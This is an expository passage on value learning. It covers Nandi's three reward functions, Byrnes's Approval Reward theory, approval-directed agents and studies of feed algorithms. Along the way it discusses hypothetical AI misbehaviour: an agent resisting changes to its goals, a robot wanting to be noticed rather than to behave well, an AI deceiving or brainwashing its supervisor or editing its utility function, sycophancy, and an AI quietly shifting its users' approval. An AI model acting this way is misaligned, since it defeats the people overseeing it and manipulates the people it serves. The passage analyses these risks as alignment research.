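Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward. Reward is what the agent receives at a given moment, and the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. Sotala proposed that human values are concepts people have learned to associate with reward, and that the brain records their value at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. A person attacked on a certain street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there, because the feeling has spread from the attack to the situations that lead to it. People can also come to value a concept for its own sake and continue to do so after the original reward has stopped.

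An AI using this definition would find out what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to the person's concepts, and use the map to rank outcomes. If it was unsure about a possible future, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it. A crude version might rewrite the person's brain so that they enjoyed everything. To prevent this, Sotala would have the AI avoid any action the person would not approve of under their existing values.

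Sotala knew that feelings don't account for all wanting, but he focused on liking because wanting without liking seemed to him closer to an unwelcome compulsion. He called this choice a preliminary conjecture. His definition has no separate place for approving, so an addict's wish to quit counts as a bad feeling about the concept of being a drug user. Sotala admitted that his framework did not fully explain why people act against such wishes. Alexander's answer, that self-approval is a weak reward, would provide part of the explanation. Sotala's framework was also too vague to make new predictions. He expected that the order in which people consider moral dilemmas could change the values they end up with.

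### Inferring goals from behavior

The usual technical approach to value learning infers values from behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, explains that this is hard because the simplest assumption, that people pursue a single goal perfectly, is false. Nobody knows exactly how people fall short, so a programmer can't specify that instead. Shah tried to have a program learn the goal and the shortcomings together.

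*Preferences over non-rewards* represents the person being observed as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planning method that turns it into action. If a man on a diet eats a slice of cake, he may be a good planner whose R favors cake or a bad planner whose R favors the diet, and his eating the cake is equally good evidence for both. People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish not to crave cake, and these don't fit neatly into R.

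Newer methods have the same problem. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers, also assumes that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, warns that people's actions may not reflect what they desire.

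### Three reward functions

Nandi (2018) proposed that an AI learn a separate reward function for each of Alexander's attitudes. The post, *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, appeared on the AI Alignment Forum on 13 November 2018. It cites Alexander's essay and gives new examples for most of his eight combinations. A person running just before the runner's high, for example, wants and approves of the running but does not enjoy it.

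Nandi attributes the framework of preference types to a 2009 paper by Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, but the components in that paper's title are liking, wanting and *learning*. Approving comes from Alexander, so the "large body of research" that Nandi gives as a reason for choosing the three types supports wanting and liking much better than it supports approving.

To measure liking, researchers would record people's facial expressions during an activity. They would infer wanting from the same people's behavior, using inverse reinforcement learning, and measure approving by asking them to rate a list of possible states. For example, a household robot could watch its owner's face and actions in the living room and ask how much the owner approved of each state of the room. The researchers would then put the three sets of scores on a common scale.

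These measurements would not separate the attitudes cleanly. If Alexander is right, behavior reflects the sum of approval, other rewards and effort, so a reward function inferred from behavior would include some approval. A dislike of effort would also appear in it as a lack of wanting. When people give ratings, they may choose the answer that makes them look good.

Nandi looked for ways to combine the scores in fields that deal with conflicting preferences, and took three requirements from them. The combined score should preserve order, so that a state with higher liking, wanting and approving than another also ranks higher overall. Approval, or some set of constitutional values, should be able to veto a result. The rule should also be averse to inequality, keeping the three scores within a certain range of each other. The post then compares several rules, using the example of a dieter with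 a sweet tooth. Writing L, W and A for liking, wanting and approving, the rules are:

- **Wanting alone:** the score is W.
- **Squared distance:** the score is −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)², which is higher the closer all three are to 100.
- **Threshold:** the score is the lowest of the three if that is below −5. Otherwise it is A if A is below 0, and the average of the three if it is not.

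The first three columns of numbers are Nandi's, and the others follow from the rules.

| State | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Wanting alone | Squared distance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 | 20 | −27,525 | −10 |
| Sees sugar and resists | 0 | −20 | 5 | −20 | −33,425 | −20 |
| Never sees sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −29,025 | 1.67 |

Eating the sugar ranks highest under wanting alone and squared distance, and never seeing it ranks highest under the threshold rule. Nandi doesn't discuss the rest of the ranking, but all three rules place eating the sugar above resisting it, although the dieter approves of resisting and disapproves of eating. Under the threshold rule, a strong aversion counts against a state just as strong disapproval does. A robot that followed this rule would keep sugar out of sight, much as Alexander's dieter avoids buying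 sweets, but once the dieter had seen the sugar, it would rank eating it above resisting. Of the rules in the post, only the one based on approving alone favors resisting.

Nandi describes the squared-distance rule as averse to inequality, yet here it selects the state with the most unequal scores. Multiplying it out shows why:

score = −30,000 + 200(L + W + A) − (L² + W² + A²)

For eating the sugar, the sum of the scores adds 3,000 and the squares subtract only 525. When scores are far below 100, the rule mostly adds them up, so the result depends on the units. If the numbers for wanting were half as large, eating the sugar would score −29,225 and never seeing it would have the highest score. Nandi says that the scores should be put on a common scale but doesn't say how to choose one, and in this example that choice can decide what the robot does.

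The threshold rule also fails a requirement that Nandi says it meets. A state with scores of (−4, −4, −1) for liking, wanting and approving gets −1, because its lowest score is above −5 and its approval is negative. A state with (−3, −3, 1) is better on all three scores but gets their average, about −1.67. The fault occurs where the rule switches from approval to the average, because the average there can be as low as −3.33. Adding 3.33 to every average would fix this without changing the order in the diet example.

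### Choosing a rule

Nandi expected the best rule to vary from case to case, and suggested asking people how they would like their preferences combined. Their answers would be stated preferences, which the post uses as its measure of approving, so approving would strongly influence the rule even if the rule gave it no special weight. Another suggestion was to fit the rule to a more complete measure, such as how satisfied people are in hindsight.

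Nandi also cites evidence that people prioritize liking in the short term and approving in the long term. If people discount the future at a different rate for each attitude, a single reward function can't represent all three unless the state includes time.

The proposal is more convincing as a way to detect mistakes. An AI with only one measure of what someone values has no easy way to tell when that measure is wrong. If the dieter reaches for the sugar but says he disapproves of eating it, the conflict gives the AI a reason to ask him before acting. The AI doesn't need a formula for combining the scores to notice this conflict, and the check would be useful even if the three types were only a rough description of the mind.

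Commenters suggested other types. One proposed "deserving", because some people who were emotionally abused as children want to be happy but don't feel that they deserve it. Another mentioned a soldier who obeys an order without liking, wanting or approving of it.

One commenter raised a deeper objection, to the categories themselves. The commenter argued that because all of these attitudes eventually affect decisions, the rule for combining them might have to be very complicated and depend on factors that cut across the three types. For example, whether the dieter should have the sugar may depend on his health or on whether it is his birthday, and a person could know all three scores without knowing either. If the rule needs that much other information, separating the scores first may achieve little.

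A similar dispute followed a later LessWrong post, *The heterogeneity of human value types*. A commenter objected that programmers who designed representations of these types by hand would face the same difficulty as an AI that learned its own, since either way it is hard to tell whether a representation captures what matters. The post's author agreed that labeling a value as, say, a religious taboo or a food preference would be pointless unless the label affected the AI's computations.

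An experiment could test whether Nandi's labels meet that standard by checking whether the three scores predict how people resolve their own conflicts better than behavior alone does. Nandi proposed a small questionnaire study, followed by training a learning system on the combined scores to see whether it behaved as people wished. The 2018 post contains no data from such a study, and no one appears to have published any since.

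## Approval as a reward signal in people and machines, 2023 to 2026

Alexander thought approval was a weak reward, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, thinks it drives much of human life. In November 2025 he described an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes people feel good when others seem pleased with them or with what they are doing, and bad when others seem displeased. He treats the brain as a learning system whose built-in reward function combines this drive with dozens of others, including those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

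### From other people's reactions to pride

The reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It is also much stronger when the approval comes from a friend or someone admired than when it comes from an enemy or someone unimportant. Byrnes uses this to explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

Imagined approval is also rewarding. It gives only a "faint echo" of the real reward, but it is available immediately and takes only a shift of attention. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone he respected complimented one of his posts, he used to feel an urge to reread it. He eventually decided that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. On his account, pride is often the feeling of this imagined approval. Someone whose friends admire baggy jeans feels a little of this pride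 when he puts on a pair, even if he is alone.

Byrnes explains ego-syntonic desires in the same way. When people picture themselves, they tend to picture how they look to others, so a desire feels good to have if others would admire it. He imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Which desire the person sees as their own depends on their friends. If their friends love the outdoors and look down on reading, they will say they skipped their walk because they are addicted to a dumb book. With bookish friends, they will blame restlessness for keeping them from reading.

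Alexander had explained this pattern with Trivers's theory of self-deception. Byrnes rejects the idea of a special instinct for self-deception as neuroscientifically implausible and thinks ordinary reward learning is enough to explain the pattern. His explanation is simpler, but like Alexander's, it has not been confirmed. It relies on groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem that, he acknowledges, nobody has yet identified. His idea resembles Alexander's, but he does not cite the 2011 essay when presenting it, and no influence is known.

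### How strong is the reward?

Byrnes developed the idea a month later in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. One of his examples is a person who saves money today to buy a car in three months. Byrnes thinks that the saver usually gets an immediate reward that outweighs the unpleasantness of saving, from feeling proud of the plan and telling friends about it, or imagining telling them. Another example is an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor. The student has never been a doctor, so past rewards from practicing medicine can't explain the choice. Byrnes claims that approval is almost always what makes the class attractive now.

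Both writers therefore treat approval as an immediate reward, but they disagree about its size. Alexander argues that approval of a hard task is too weak to outweigh the effort, while in Byrnes's example, the saver's reward from approval outweighs the drawbacks of saving. The disagreement comes partly from what they count as approval. Alexander separates self-approval from praise, which he agrees can be a strong reward. Byrnes combines them because he thinks people learn to approve of themselves by imagining the approval of others.

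Although they reach different conclusions, Byrnes agrees with Alexander that a single imagined compliment is a weak reward. Imagining one takes almost no effort, and by Alexander's reasoning a weak reward can control acts that easy, so people should imagine compliments constantly, as Byrnes says they do. But many small rewards may not add up to one large one. Fifty pleasant thoughts about thrift during the week may not help someone much in resisting a purchase on Saturday. A person can also enjoy imagining that he speaks Swahili without studying it.

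One commenter complained that a concept that explains saving for a car could explain almost anything, and asked what it predicted that other theories didn't. Another, whose aging parents had started exercising only partly for their child's approval, thought the pleasure came from making progress. Byrnes replied that Approval Reward is one drive among dozens, and that a hungry person may carry out an hour-long plan to buy food while feeling embarrassed about it. He thus concedes that people can follow a plan without approval, but doesn't say how often they do. Researchers could compare savers whose friends admire thrift with savers whose friends find it stingy. If progress is the main reward, the two groups should persist about equally.

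A third commenter asked how approval could lead people to punish rule-breakers before anyone had learned that punishing earns approval. Byrnes answered that the anger begins for other reasons, and approval then keeps the punishment going. If Alice wants pizza and her sister pushes for sushi, Alice gets angry because she may not get pizza. Onlookers learn that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Someone who wants to impress a friend can then show that she shares the friend's tastes by getting angry at people who do things the friend dislikes.

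### Why people and imagined AIs seem so different

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain a dispute about AI. Many researchers who think alignment is hard expect powerful AIs to be ruthless consequentialists, which pursue their goals by whatever means work best. Others point out that neither people nor today's language models behave this way. Byrnes is one of the pessimists, but he thinks they should explain why people are different.

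His explanation begins with desires about desires. If an AI wants to cure cancer, continuing to want this makes a cure more likely, so it also wants to keep that goal. Its preferences about its own desires follow from the desires themselves. In people, the reward responds to the thought of having a desire, so someone can want candy and dislike being a person who wants it. The agent these researchers imagine would have no such conflict, so in Alexander's terms it would almost always want and approve of the same things.

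People are usually content for their values to change as they grow up if they would admire the result, while the imagined agent, which lacks Approval Reward, resists any change to its goals. When people reflect, they may look for ways to overcome their urges in favor of desires they approve of, but the agent would only get better at pursuing what it already wanted. People also take pride in obeying norms and will go to some trouble to punish violators. Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people do this, and he thinks institutions depend on it more than on checks and balances.

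People are also suspicious of long-term plans that bring no immediate approval. When people take high-paying jobs to give the money to charity, strangers tend to assume that they are lying and just want the money. Byrnes thinks this is because strangers can't see where the approval comes from.

He thinks rewarding an AI for good behavior would not produce the same pride. He expects that if a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed a robot following rules, the robot would learn to want to be *noticed* following them.

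One angry commenter objected to treating ruthlessness as the default. The commenter argued that most humans, the only known example of human-level general intelligence, are social, and that the theory wrongly treated this evidence as an anomaly. Byrnes answered that an AI that searches for the actions that best achieve an objective will be ruthless unless its designers prevent it, and that some people are both capable and sociopathic. The existence of such people shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but not which AI designs will lack it.

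Another commenter suggested that any intelligent agent facing an unpredictable world might learn to seek approval because it is a good general policy. Byrnes compared this to wearing boots in the snow. As he learned why boots were a good idea, he also learned when he could do without them. A capable agent could likewise stop seeking approval once it no longer needed anyone's help.

### Would approval make an AI safe?

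Language models learn from human writing, so Byrnes expects them to show some of the behavior that Approval Reward produces in people. He takes no position on whether that behavior would last as the models became more powerful, because he doesn't expect them to reach human-level general intelligence. His theory is therefore least informative about the most widely used AI systems. A commenter argued that further training could either weaken the approval-seeking that models pick up from human text or strengthen it until they became sycophantic.

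Byrnes is more definite about other designs. He says an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, which nobody knows how to do. He doesn't think the human kind of approval can fit into the framework of an ideal utility maximizer.

He also has "strong concerns" about whether Approval Reward would work in an AI, though he has no proof that it couldn't. One commenter worried that an AI might find clever ways to fool the people whose approval it sought, or alter the part of itself that represented them. Another described doing something similar to their own mind. They had been "pathologically selfless" until they replaced the imagined judge of their actions with a fictional character of their choosing. They then began to feel proud of acting selfishly, and their emotional reactions to the deaths of loved ones largely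 disappeared. This single self-report illustrates how approval can remain a strong motive while its standard changes.

An AI with a working approval drive might also ignore what people think and care only about the approval of other AIs. One commenter pointed out that people know birds have preferences but don't ask whether birds approve of what people eat. Even an AI that cared what people think might adopt the norms of a powerful group or a cruel majority. Byrnes replied that these risks are hard to judge without a concrete design.

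### Approval-directed agents

In March 2026 Byrnes connected his theory to an older proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for approval-directed agents, which do only what their human supervisor would approve of. Such an agent wouldn't lie to the supervisor, for example, because the supervisor wouldn't want it to.

Byrnes follows a 2018 analysis by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An AI that tries to maximize the output of its utility function could succeed by editing the function. To prevent this, designers can have the AI judge every plan by its current function, which gives a low score to the plan to edit it. Similarly, an AI that tries to get high ratings from a person could succeed by deceiving or brainwashing the person. The matching solution is to judge each plan by what the person thinks of it now, before any brainwashing.

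No supervisor could do this directly, because an AI would probably have to evaluate plans billions or trillions of times, in a form people can't read. It would therefore need a learned model of the supervisor, and the model might be wrong. The supervisor may also know too little. Someone who has never heard of a technique in advanced nanotechnology can't say whether it is worth trying.

Byrnes thinks that pride shows the idea can work in at least one kind of intelligent mind. He imagines Alex, who admires an honest man named Hugh and would love his approval. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines how Hugh would react to it, so the plan feels bad before he tries it.

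The example also shows that the method requires Alex's idea of Hugh to be accurate and to include a dislike of deception, and requires Alex not to change it. The commenter who replaced their inner judge did not meet the last condition. Another commenter asked what would correct an imagined judge whose opinions drifted from what was good. Byrnes had no answer and said he was offering a case study, not a plan. When asked how designers should use it, he compared himself to the Wright brothers, who learned from birds without trying to build one.

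### What people do and what they ask for

Social media companies have mostly trained their systems on user behavior. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the results with what users said they wanted. The study is independent of Alexander's essay.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting replies, likes and other engagement. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the newest tweets, in standard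 deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see more such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

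Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet they barely preferred its choices to the newest tweets overall, and for politics they preferred the newest ones. The conflict between behavior and stated preference is therefore clearest for politics. For everything else, the algorithm served users only slightly better than showing them the newest tweets.

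The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People may sincerely ask for a feed that flatters their group. The small pool of tweets could have exaggerated this result, since about half of them came from the engagement algorithm and few may have been civil tweets from opponents.

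A stated preference is only a proxy for approval. Someone may ask for more celebrity gossip because she enjoys it and still think it beneath her. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring approval by asking 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring and tradition. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' own values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study, Republicans' values had a slightly positive correlation with those the algorithm promoted.

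The posts that people liked and reposted fit their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not. This roughly fits Alexander's argument, since a like takes one tap and a reply takes some work. Anger is probably a better explanation, because it makes an argumentative reply rewarding enough to outweigh both the effort and any disapproval. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so its algorithm may learn most from replies, which people's values explain least. Epstein and colleagues have not tested the anger explanation directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

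### Beyond preferences

Replacing clicks with survey answers would still leave an AI with a list of preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, including Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter study, argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that no such list adequately represents what people value. A preference only ranks one option above another. The person could be disposed to choose the higher-ranked option, like it more, or judge it better all things considered.

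These three meanings come close to wanting, liking and approving, although the third differs somewhat from approving. A tired student may approve of studying Swahili and still judge that, all things considered, she should go to bed. More importantly, none of the three gives the reason for the ranking, which an AI needs to predict what someone would endorse in a new situation. People's reasons involve concepts such as health, humor and helpfulness, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, an AI has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier.

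Some values are also hard to compare. A person choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a rich country without political freedom may find that neither option is better, but that they aren't equal either. Giving each option a single score forces a ranking. This is a problem for Nandi's proposal to combine three reward functions, because most of the combining rules assume that enough of one attitude can make up for a lack of another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead describe a process in which people evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another where they can, and then decide, sometimes without a complete ranking.

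They conclude that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Agreeing to a standard is also a form of approval, but people would be approving of how the AI behaves and wouldn't have to settle which of their own desires are really theirs.

Later papers have mostly accepted the criticism but disagreed about what should replace preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the view that people who rate a language model's answers are judging whether each answer is good of its kind, rather than revealing what users want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) would sometimes let the standards of a role override preferences. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further, arguing that even coherent, widely accepted preferences often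 lead societies toward dysfunction.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a difficulty for any theory that treats approval as the final standard. People have preferences at several levels, from passing impulses to lasting commitments, and it is unclear which level an AI should follow. They also form preferences while using the AI. An AI could therefore gradually change what its users approve of and satisfy them completely, and their approval would not show that anything had gone wrong.
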